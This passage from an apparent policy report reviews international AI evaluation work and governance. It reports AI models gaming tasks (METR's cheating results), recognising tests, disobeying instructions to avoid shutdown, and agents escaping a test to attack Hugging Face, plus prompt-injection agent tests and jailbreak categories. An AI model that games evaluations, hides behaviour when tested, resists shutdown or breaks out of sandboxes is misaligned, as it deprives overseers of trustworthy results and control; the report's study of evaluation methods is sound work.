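In the next exercise the Network looked at whether a model's safeguards hold when people write to it in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, give the full results. Members translated over 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards).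 Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was their weakest area. (The report gives the size of both models as 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the open version of Mistral Large has 123 billion, so a reader who wanted to repeat the test could not be sure which model to use.)

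A third language model also judged every answer, and its disagreements with the human reviewers matter more for comparing countries. They disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice, where the judge model treated the warning as enough to make the answer safe. Two governments could report different levels of safety from identical answers if one used human reviewers and the other used a language model.

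Human reviewers judge answers by their own context. Canada's institute translated prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did. The results also rest on a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. Reviewers' context should affect a cyber test less, because hacking depends less on local law than fraud or privacy does.

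The same exercise included hacking tests of Mistral Large, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain ran the 40 Cybench tasks ten times each in English and Korean, 800 runs in all. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. This time members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same software, Britain's Inspect, and the review went faster than it had in November. But one institute ran all the tests, so the exercise could not show whether two institutes would get the same score.

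### Testing agents

In July 2025 the Network published its largest exercise so far, on AI agents. Australia's contribution drew on five outside research groups, and the main aim was to improve methods rather than rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The full report is *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

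Singapore led the half of the exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as e-mail and payment functions. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal something, and the agent passed if the instruction had no effect. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Two further models served as judges. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, which is more than in most languages of the earlier exercise. For example, the judges classed a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign.

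The Farsi results show how a safety score can mislead. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers concluded that this was because the models were worse in Farsi at using the tools they needed to do harm, not because they were more careful. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities in the language improve.

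Singapore and South Korea have followed up with a smaller test of whether agents expose data during routine work, with no attacker involved. They chose the subject because the larger exercise had shown that agents have difficulty handling sensitive data even in harmless tasks (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

The other half of the 2025 exercise comes closest to the running example. Testers from Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. They all started with ten attempts at each task, at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.) Each institute then changed some settings and kept the rest constant.

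Most changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. These results are encouraging, but they come from two fairly weak models and two alternative prompts, and the SQuAD scores show that prompting can matter a lot.

Temperature did matter for one model, though the report contradicts itself about which. In the statistical analysis, Model E got worse at higher temperatures, and its average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest setting and the highest. The list of key findings names Model F instead, and AISI's summary repeats this. The detailed figures suggest it was Model E. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F was steadier because two other settings, top-p and top-k, already limited its choice of words. Two countries that agreed only on a temperature could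 therefore still run different tests.

Faults in the test environment were common, with signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, which both agents failed every time, an agent could not download a file that opened normally in a browser. Stronger models would probably have worked around such faults. But in a test for a dangerous ability, a fault makes the model look safer than it is, so its developer has no reason to complain.

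The number of attempts causes a different problem. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same with 39. For tasks like these the score depends on whether testers report the average success rate or the chance of at least one success. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

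$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a $p = 0.2$ chance of success on each of $k = 10$ independent attempts, its average success rate is 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once is 89%. With a threshold of 50%, a country that uses the average would class the model as harmless, while a country that uses the chance of at least one success would class it as dangerous from the same logs. The higher figure is the relevant one if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while the average is more informative if the attacker gets caught after one failure.

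Some settings also go out of date. In 2025, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, so a standards writer might have set the limit at 2.5 million. Seah and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for more capable models, and AISI has found with other models that a higher limit changes the measured ability. An agreement would do better to specify a procedure, such as raising the limit until the score stops improving, rather than a fixed number.

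### What the Network has agreed on

In February 2026, the Network's members listed eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agree that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and decide whether they are measuring a model's best or ordinary performance. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in plain language, give uncertainty estimates, and take account of other languages and cultures.

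Three institutes could follow all of this and still get 82.7, 77.5 and 73.3 on the same benchmark, but readers of their reports could at least see why the scores differed.

The open questions are whether evaluators should start from a theory of how an ability leads to harm, what they should do first when money is short, what they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. The agreed point about uncertainty also leaves open which statistical method to use. In NIST AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST analysed the scores of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that one family of methods often gives a more precise margin of error than the usual ones. Two countries using different methods could therefore report different margins for the same scores.

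The July 2026 guidance is more specific. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test a model and are neither its developer nor its user, and it builds on another NIST document, NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests. NIST released that document as a draft, open for comment until 31 March, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents its practices as voluntary. The Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the hosting company, the version of their own code and every setting; to keep full logs; to start with small trial runs; and to check automated judges against human ones. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they get the model.

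A team that followed this advice would probably have caught the GSM8K error by itself, because it would have compared its early results with published scores, including the developer's own, and investigated large differences. That check is less useful for tests of hacking ability. If a developer reported a low score because it didn't try very hard to get a high one, an evaluator who gets the same score will be wrongly reassured.

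The guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves out much of what a cyber test before release would need:

| A cyber test needs | What the guidance of July 2026 covers |
|---|---|
| Documented versions, prompts and settings, and identical scoring | Covered in detail |
| New tasks that no model has seen | Only the use of existing tests, not the writing of new ones |
| Agents that work their way through a simulated network | Left out, though many of the practices apply |
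| Attempts to get round the model's safeguards (red-teaming) | Left out |
| Whether the model attacks outsiders without being asked (its propensities) | Left out |
| How much the model helps a human attacker (uplift) | Left out |
| What a given score means for a decision to release | Left out |

The Network started with automated tests because it expects them to be among the first that new evaluators run, and it refers readers to other documents for most of the rest. After the Seoul meeting, its members began work on further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until they finish it, the Network's shared guidance covers how to measure whether a model can answer questions about hacking, but members have only the lessons of the Network's 2025 exercise to help them measure whether a model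 can carry out hacking itself.

### One evaluator with three results

Even a single evaluator can get different results from the same test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, by which METR means getting a task marked as solved without doing the work properly. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

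| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three estimates used the same model, tasks and logs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement, partly because its suite has too few hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

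The result also depended on the tester's access to the model. METR could read the model's raw reasoning and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested before, according to R&D World. Even with the same tasks and scoring rule, a foreign tester who saw only the finished work would probably miss some of the cheating, count those attempts as successes and report a longer time horizon.

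It is unclear whether cheating in a cyber test should count as failure. METR's rule makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether the model can do the work it was given. But a model that breaks into the computer that keeps the score has demonstrated a hacking skill, possibly a greater one than the task required. Under the usual rule, the agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn about their scorer, would have received no credit for the attack. The Network's guidance describes how to prevent and detect cheating, but not how to score it. Testers could report separately how many tasks the model solved as intended, solved by other means, and did not solve.

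### How much to publish

The institutes found many of the differences in their joint tests by showing each other their code and logs. This is harmless for school arithmetic, but the records of a cyber test could help attackers. Publishing the tasks also lets developers train on them, which spoils the test. If testers keep everything secret, however, nobody else can find further parsing errors.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed that the British and American institutes, which both have frontier developers in their countries, share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

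In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED) in July 2026, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators publish as much as they can by default: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest.

Evaluators should withhold datasets about weapons or cyber attacks and methods for getting round safeguards. They should also withhold part of every test set to keep it out of training data. They can instead describe how they built and checked a dataset and give some invented examples. The public gets the least information, trusted bodies such as governments and the Network's members can see sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the model.

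The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, uses the opposite default for tests of biological risk. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also has three tiers (public, trusted experts and private), but information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that this is safe. The Canadian default seems better for cyber tests, at least for settings and scoring rules, which caused much of the disagreement in the joint tests and would help an attacker very little.

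The Canadian answer works best among governments that already trust each other. China does not belong to the Network, so it would get only the public version. The classified American standards for cyber tests may be closed even to allies. As a compromise, an evaluator could run other people's models on data that it never releases. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST began such a programme in August, although it deals with image analysis for now. This approach protects the data, but a second country still cannot check the evaluator's work.

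Two countries with secret tests could find out how their scores correspond by each running its own test on the same open models. Suppose four such models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the British test and 30, 50, 70 and 90 on the American one. A score of 70 on the American test then corresponds to about 60 on the British test, and neither country has had to show the other its tasks. AISI and its American counterpart could start with Kimi K3, which they have already assessed together. The method doesn't work for models more capable than the best open model, and the frontier models that governments worry about most usually are.

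## Getting governments to accept one account of the evidence

Two governments can get the same score for a model and still disagree about what it means. If the model finds flaws in software that people have relied on for decades, one government may see it as a weapon and the other as a tool for repairing software. On other subjects, states have handled such disputes by asking scientists for a joint assessment, which summarizes the published research in terms officials can use. A delegate who disputes a fact in the assessment has to argue with the scientists as well as the other delegates.

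An assessment's influence depends on who appoints the authors, how much agreement a finding needs, and who approves the text. Authors picked by one government may not convince the others, but if every government sends its own, some will defend a national position. If findings must be unanimous, a single author can remove one. A chair who decides alone can keep it, but the report then represents fewer people's views. Governments that approve a text will find it hard to reject later, though they may first delete findings that embarrass them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) offered a design meant to secure both scientific rigour and political legitimacy, but most of these choices trade some of one for the other.

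### Three assessments of AI

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, to produce it. According to the UK government (2025), Britain agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's science ministry, DSIT, gives the chair ultimate responsibility for the report.

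The UN's panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General proposed them and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and they have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

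The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) came out of a two-day meeting that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended, and the contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed on what researchers should study, which is much easier than agreeing on what governments should do.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
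|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without recommending policy | Set priorities for technical safety research |
| Backing | 29 governments | The UN General Assembly, over US objections | Singapore's government, as organiser |
| Final text | The chair decides | "Broad consensus" of the 40 members | Several rounds of comments from a steering committee and participants |
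| Cyber attacks | Criminals and states use AI, but it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more | Models find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, which helps both sides | The strongest hacking abilities will probably spread and cause disruption within months |
| Biological weapons | Developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that models would help novices | AI lowers the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood | A major AI-enabled attack may be possible within months or years |
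| Loss of control | Experts disagree about how likely it is, and current systems lack the necessary abilities | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | Models that recognise tests already hamper testing and are an early warning |

The three assessments differ most on biological weapons. They probably share much of their evidence, but different kinds of experts wrote them. The Singapore meeting brought together people who mostly work on AI safety, while the UN panel also has doctors, economists and a philosopher. Neither sentence is much use to a minister. "Within months or years" is so wide that almost nothing could refute it, and it rests on developers' tests that fail to rule out a high risk, which is weaker evidence than tests that show one. The UN wording is less likely to be wrong, but a minister couldn't judge from it how worried to be.

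At the launch, Ressa described how her panel settled such points, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. With 40 scientists from different backgrounds, she said, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum that all of them agree on. But the panel's own disclaimer says that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. A government that dislikes the finding on loss of control can therefore ask how many of the 40 support it. In February, Britain's representative had asked the members to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to publish it. The members' account of their work mentions a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones, but no rule for settling disputes.

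The three assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the first, co-chairs the second and sits on the steering committee of the third. Many of the research proposals in the Singapore assessment come from the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel cites the same report for its account of AI that diverges from human goals. A sceptical government may fairly give agreement among the three less weight than agreement among three independent assessments.

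For the cyber test, the most relevant part of the UN report is its discussion of Anthropic's Mythos model. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after a monthly average of 20 to 30 in 2025. That is 14 to 21 times as many. (The panel calls it a 1,000% surge, which would be only 11 times as many.)

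Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic and Mozilla. The panel complains that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and its own assessment has the same weakness. The Firefox count is still fairly solid, because Mozilla had to write the fixes. But it measures what defenders found with early access to the model, and is weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed.

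### How states voted on the UN panel

The General Assembly founded the panel on 26 August 2025 with Resolution 79/325, according to Minkara, who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution passed by consensus. The UN meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows that the United States let the AI resolution through but demanded a vote on a different text that day and cast the only vote against it.

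Six months later it demanded a vote on the 40 names. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

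The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and invoked sovereignty. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which receives the panel's reports, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

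The panel had not yet written anything, so none of this concerned the evidence, and better science would not have changed the American vote. The panel has no power to regulate, and its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. Bengio defended that limit at the launch, saying recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide evidence.

The panel does not always limit itself to describing the evidence. In the preliminary report, its members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists, which is very close to what the United States had objected to. At the launch, the Secretary-General told governments not to wait, then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. These statements would not have reassured American officials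 who suspected that the UN wanted a role in governing AI.

A vote for the panel did not commit a state to its findings, and governments have never voted on the report itself. Ukraine joined a statement welcoming the panel but abstained because the Russian nominee had close links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to treat help for countries with less capacity as a core issue. One small sign of acceptance is that *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), an article by China's state news agency Xinhua, repeated Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

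### Line-by-line approval of climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a much larger part in the text. Its main reports go through these steps:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors from among them.
2. The authors assess existing research and do no new research of their own. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second.
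3. The authors draft a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments send written comments on it.
4. Delegates go through the summary line by line. A sentence passes when no delegation objects to it any longer. The authors are in the room and can reject wording that the underlying chapters do not support.
5. The governments then accept the chapters as a whole, without editing each line.

A state that has approved a sentence can't easily call it one-sided in later negotiations. In 1995, IPCC delegates in Madrid argued over an adjective and settled on a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2021, delegates approved a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal". The IPCC had 195 member governments by then, including some that depend on selling oil.

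The procedure took about three and a half years for the 2021 report. The IPCC chose the authors in early 2018, and governments approved the summary in August 2021. The approval session lasted only two weeks, so most of the time went into writing and reviewing.

At a session in Berlin in 2014, government delegates cut about three quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to lead the chapter on that subject, described the session in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Delegates would approve the section only without the text that made any one government uncomfortable. The full chapter was left intact, but few ministers read the chapters.

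The UN's AI panel works much faster. It produced its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting, and Ressa said the writing took about six weeks. This speed was possible because governments did not have to approve the text, but that also leaves them free to ignore it.

Line-by-line approval would probably not get the United States to accept the panel's findings. It works when every delegation wants a report and argues only about the wording, but the United States objects to having the panel at all. Delegations would probably approve a sentence saying that frontier models find unknown flaws in operating systems. But China, where many of the leading open-weight models come from, might fight the finding that developers can do almost nothing about misuse of such models after release. American delegates might object to the finding that assurance of safety depends largely on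 developers' goodwill.

Governments could instead approve a few sentences on one narrow subject. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may issue short thematic briefs between its annual reports, the next of which is planned for a meeting in May 2027. Two pages on the hacking abilities of frontier models would give delegates less to bargain over than a full summary. But the panel's mandate excludes military AI, and offensive hacking is partly a military subject. The IPCC can rely on published research, whereas some of the best evidence on hacking is held by companies or classified, and a panel with one Russian and two Chinese members won't get to see it.

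Leaving governments out would not remove the caution either. Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists tend to understate changes because their profession values restraint. Ressa's description of building towards the centre suggests that AI experts do something similar.

### Acting early or waiting

The UN panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma" when making decisions with large consequences. If they act early on weak evidence, they may waste resources on a danger that doesn't exist, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm.

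Let $p$ be the probability that a danger is real, $C$ the cost of acting against it and $L$ the harm that acting would prevent. Let $s$ be the chance that a real danger does its harm before the evidence becomes clear. A government that acts now pays $C$. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger turns out not to be real, and otherwise suffers the harm or acts just in time. On average waiting costs

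$$p\,[\,sL + (1-s)\,C\,].$$

With $C = 1$, $L = 20$ and $p = 0.1$, acting now costs 1 and never acting costs 2 on average. If $s$ is 0.2, waiting costs about 0.5 and is the best choice. If $s$ is 0.6, waiting costs about 1.2, so it is better to act now. Waiting and acting now cost the same when $s$ is about 0.47. Two governments that agree on how likely the danger is can therefore still disagree about waiting if they expect different amounts of warning.

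The amount of warning depends partly on how a developer releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when evidence of harm appears, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Evidence of harm from a downloaded model is therefore much more likely to come too late. This is a reason to act on weaker evidence before the release of an open-weight model than before the release of a closed one.

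OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the usual example of acting too early. In February 2019 the company withheld the largest version of this language model because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released that version in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but critics still cite it when a developer calls a new model dangerous. False alarms can make the next warning less credible, and the formula doesn't account for this.

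The cyber abilities of 2026 illustrate the opposite error. A government that decided in 2025 to wait for proof that models could find serious flaws in well-protected software would have had that proof in April 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so anyone might be able to download a similar model between July 2026 and April 2027. If the government had prepared nothing, it could have as little as three months to get software fixed. The UN panel can write a report in that time, but the IPCC's procedure would barely have started.

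The panel's warning about AI agents came even later, ten days before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face. The panel wrote that existing oversight could not adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents, and its evidence of systems disobeying instructions in order to avoid being shut down came from laboratories.

Waiting may not bring the clarity that the formula assumes, because some models now recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that the evaluator Apollo Research found so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not regard its own tests as reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. Another year of such tests would produce more data but might not provide a better answer.

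In the running example, the choice is easier than the dilemma suggests. Testing a model before release is a way of acting early that imposes little burden, and it lowers $s$ by producing evidence sooner. Governments need to agree in advance how bad a result has to be to justify delaying a release. If they start that argument only after seeing a result, they use up the time that the test's early warning gave them.

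### Whether AI researchers speak as one group

Climate scientists had to agree among themselves before they could persuade governments. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas called groups that manage this *epistemic communities*. They are networks of experts with recognised competence who share values, a policy aim, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards for judging whether a claim is valid. Haas thought these networks have most influence when officials are unsure where their own interests lie. He had studied the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where hostile neighbours joined a common plan. The countries where marine scientists gained the most power became the plan's strongest supporters.

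AI researchers already have some of this influence. They staff the government institutes that test models, and officials are uncertain. But the researchers disagree about cause and effect when it comes to the most serious risks. Three researchers received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Two of them, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, warn that humans could lose control of AI. The third, Yann LeCun, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

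The wider field is just as divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. The two events should happen at roughly the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey and the dates may have moved, but a 69-year gap from a change of wording means that many of the researchers had no settled view.

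On hacking, researchers come much closer to what Haas described. The causal chain is short, because a model finds a flaw and somebody uses that flaw to break in. Testers in several countries share software and benchmarks, and American and Chinese contributors put their names to the Singapore priorities, which include harder tests of hacking ability. States can therefore agree on a cyber test without first settling whether AI might escape human control.

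The network around the three assessments may well be an epistemic community itself, with shared views on loss of control that much of the field rejects. Governments that consult only this network could mistake its views for those of the whole discipline. The UN panel guards against this by including people from many fields. Ressa said that the differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions. Her account should be discounted somewhat because she was presenting her own panel's work, but it fits the dispute between Bengio and LeCun, which is not about nationality.

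### Safety, security and super intelligence

Experts who agree on the facts still need words that every delegation will accept, and "safety" has become harder to agree on. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship. The Network then dropped "safety" from its name. Japan and South Korea still have AI Safety Institutes. The renamed bodies continued to test models for hacking ability, so the dispute was mostly about what else they might be expected to do in the name of "safety".

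The distinction between safety and security is hard to make in Chinese. *Anquan* means both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protection against enemies), and it also appears in the Chinese terms for national security and for the security of online content. If a text committed states to "AI safety" in English and to *anquan* in Chinese, a Chinese ministry could count censorship of a chatbot as compliance, and an American one might suspect that it had agreed to such censorship. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced the same problem and uses two terms in its Chinese documents, *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security. AI negotiators could do the same, but this works only if Chinese officials also use *anbao* domestically.

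"Super intelligence" is the newest of these terms. After the September summit in Washington, the White House said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bengio and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond the human level. A promise to test "super intelligence" before release would cover no current model under their definition, but every AI system under the White House's usage. A text on cyber tests could avoid all three terms by naming the ability it covers, such as breaking into a computer network without human help.

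## Choosing the countries and the forum

An agreement on cyber tests could have anywhere from two signatories to 193. Two governments can agree on detailed terms because each has only one partner to satisfy. Each additional government may want a clause softened, and if the agreement needs everyone's consent, the least willing government decides how far it goes. But a government that stays out can undo the agreement if its country is home to a developer the rules then don't cover. Political scientists call this a trade-off between breadth, meaning how many states take part, and depth, meaning how much the agreement changes what they would have done anyway.

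### What one more member adds and costs

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states that want a deep agreement should start with a small group. The most willing states set the level of commitment among themselves, and others join when they are ready to accept it. If every state takes part from the start, the reluctant ones help set that level and lower it. In 1996 the same three had warned that states' good record of complying with treaties may only show that most treaties require little.

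Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that adding members makes an agreement shallower only if all members must adopt the same policy. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, each have their own list of maximum tariffs, so a protectionist country can join without raising anyone else's.

Computing figures from the UN's scientific panel show how much depends on this assumption. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Suppose an agreement makes developers wait between testing a model's cyber capabilities and releasing it, so that others can repair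 the weaknesses the model has found. The United States and China would each accept a 5-day wait and all other countries a 30-day wait (these numbers are invented). Multiplying each wait by the share of computing power it applies to gives a rough measure of what the agreement achieves.

| Members | Same wait for all | Each member's own wait |
|---|---|---|
| All countries except the US and China | 3.0 | 3.0 |
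| The same countries plus the US | 4.25 | 6.75 |
| All countries | 5.0 | 7.5 |

If all countries share one waiting period, admitting the United States shortens it from 30 days to 5, but the agreement still achieves more than it did before. It would achieve less only if the United States insisted on a wait shorter than about 3.5 days (3 divided by 0.85). If each country has its own waiting period, any wait the United States accepts is a gain.

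Countries may not keep different waiting periods for long, because a French developer that has to hold a model for 30 days while its American competitor waits 5 will ask its government for the American rule. The averages also make a partial agreement look more effective than it is. If one dangerous model that anyone can download is enough to cause the harm, a rule covering 85% of computing power may protect people little better than one covering 10%.

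### What two countries could settle alone

An agreement between the United States and China would cover 90% of that computing power and nearly all developers of frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Most other countries would each add less than one percentage point of computing power. The United States and China are therefore the most important signatories for a rule about what developers must do before release.

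An agreement among only the leading countries would work for a limited time, because others could catch up. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. All other countries together have 10% of the computing power, compared with America's 75%, so they would need a little under three halvings, or about two years, to train models as capable as those American developers can train today. This estimate is rough. Catching up would take longer unless these countries pooled all their computing power, but growth in that power would shorten the time. After that, the agreement would need more members or some control over what nonmembers can buy.

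The two countries would also have no particular reason to protect other countries. When an OpenAI model got into an Australian government website, the Australians needed to know what the model could do and whom to call, and a bilateral agreement would give them neither. It would also leave out Britain's AISI, which has as much experience of testing frontier models for hacking ability as any government body, and it would do nothing about open-weight models already in circulation.

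The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September, but most diplomacy on AI has taken place in larger groups.

### How safety moved down the agenda

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that named cybersecurity among the areas of particular concern. On the second day Britain brought together a smaller group of governments and developers, without China, to discuss testing. The group accepted that governments should have a part in testing models before release. Britain had in effect used a broad group for the general text and a smaller one for the part that affected companies.

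At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders' declaration put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. This promise, still among the most specific from any of these summits, came from companies rather than states.

In February 2025 France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards adoption. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists safety among other topics. In the official text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, signatories see a need for "a global reflection integrating inter alia questions of safety, sustainable development,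 innovation" and several other topics. The columnist Parmy Olson called the result a vague agreement that did almost nothing to make the technology safer.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain did not. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) reports Britain's complaint that the statement did too little about national security. Saying less about safety therefore did not persuade the United States, which had most of the computing power, to sign, and it contributed to the refusal of Britain, which had the best-known testing institute.

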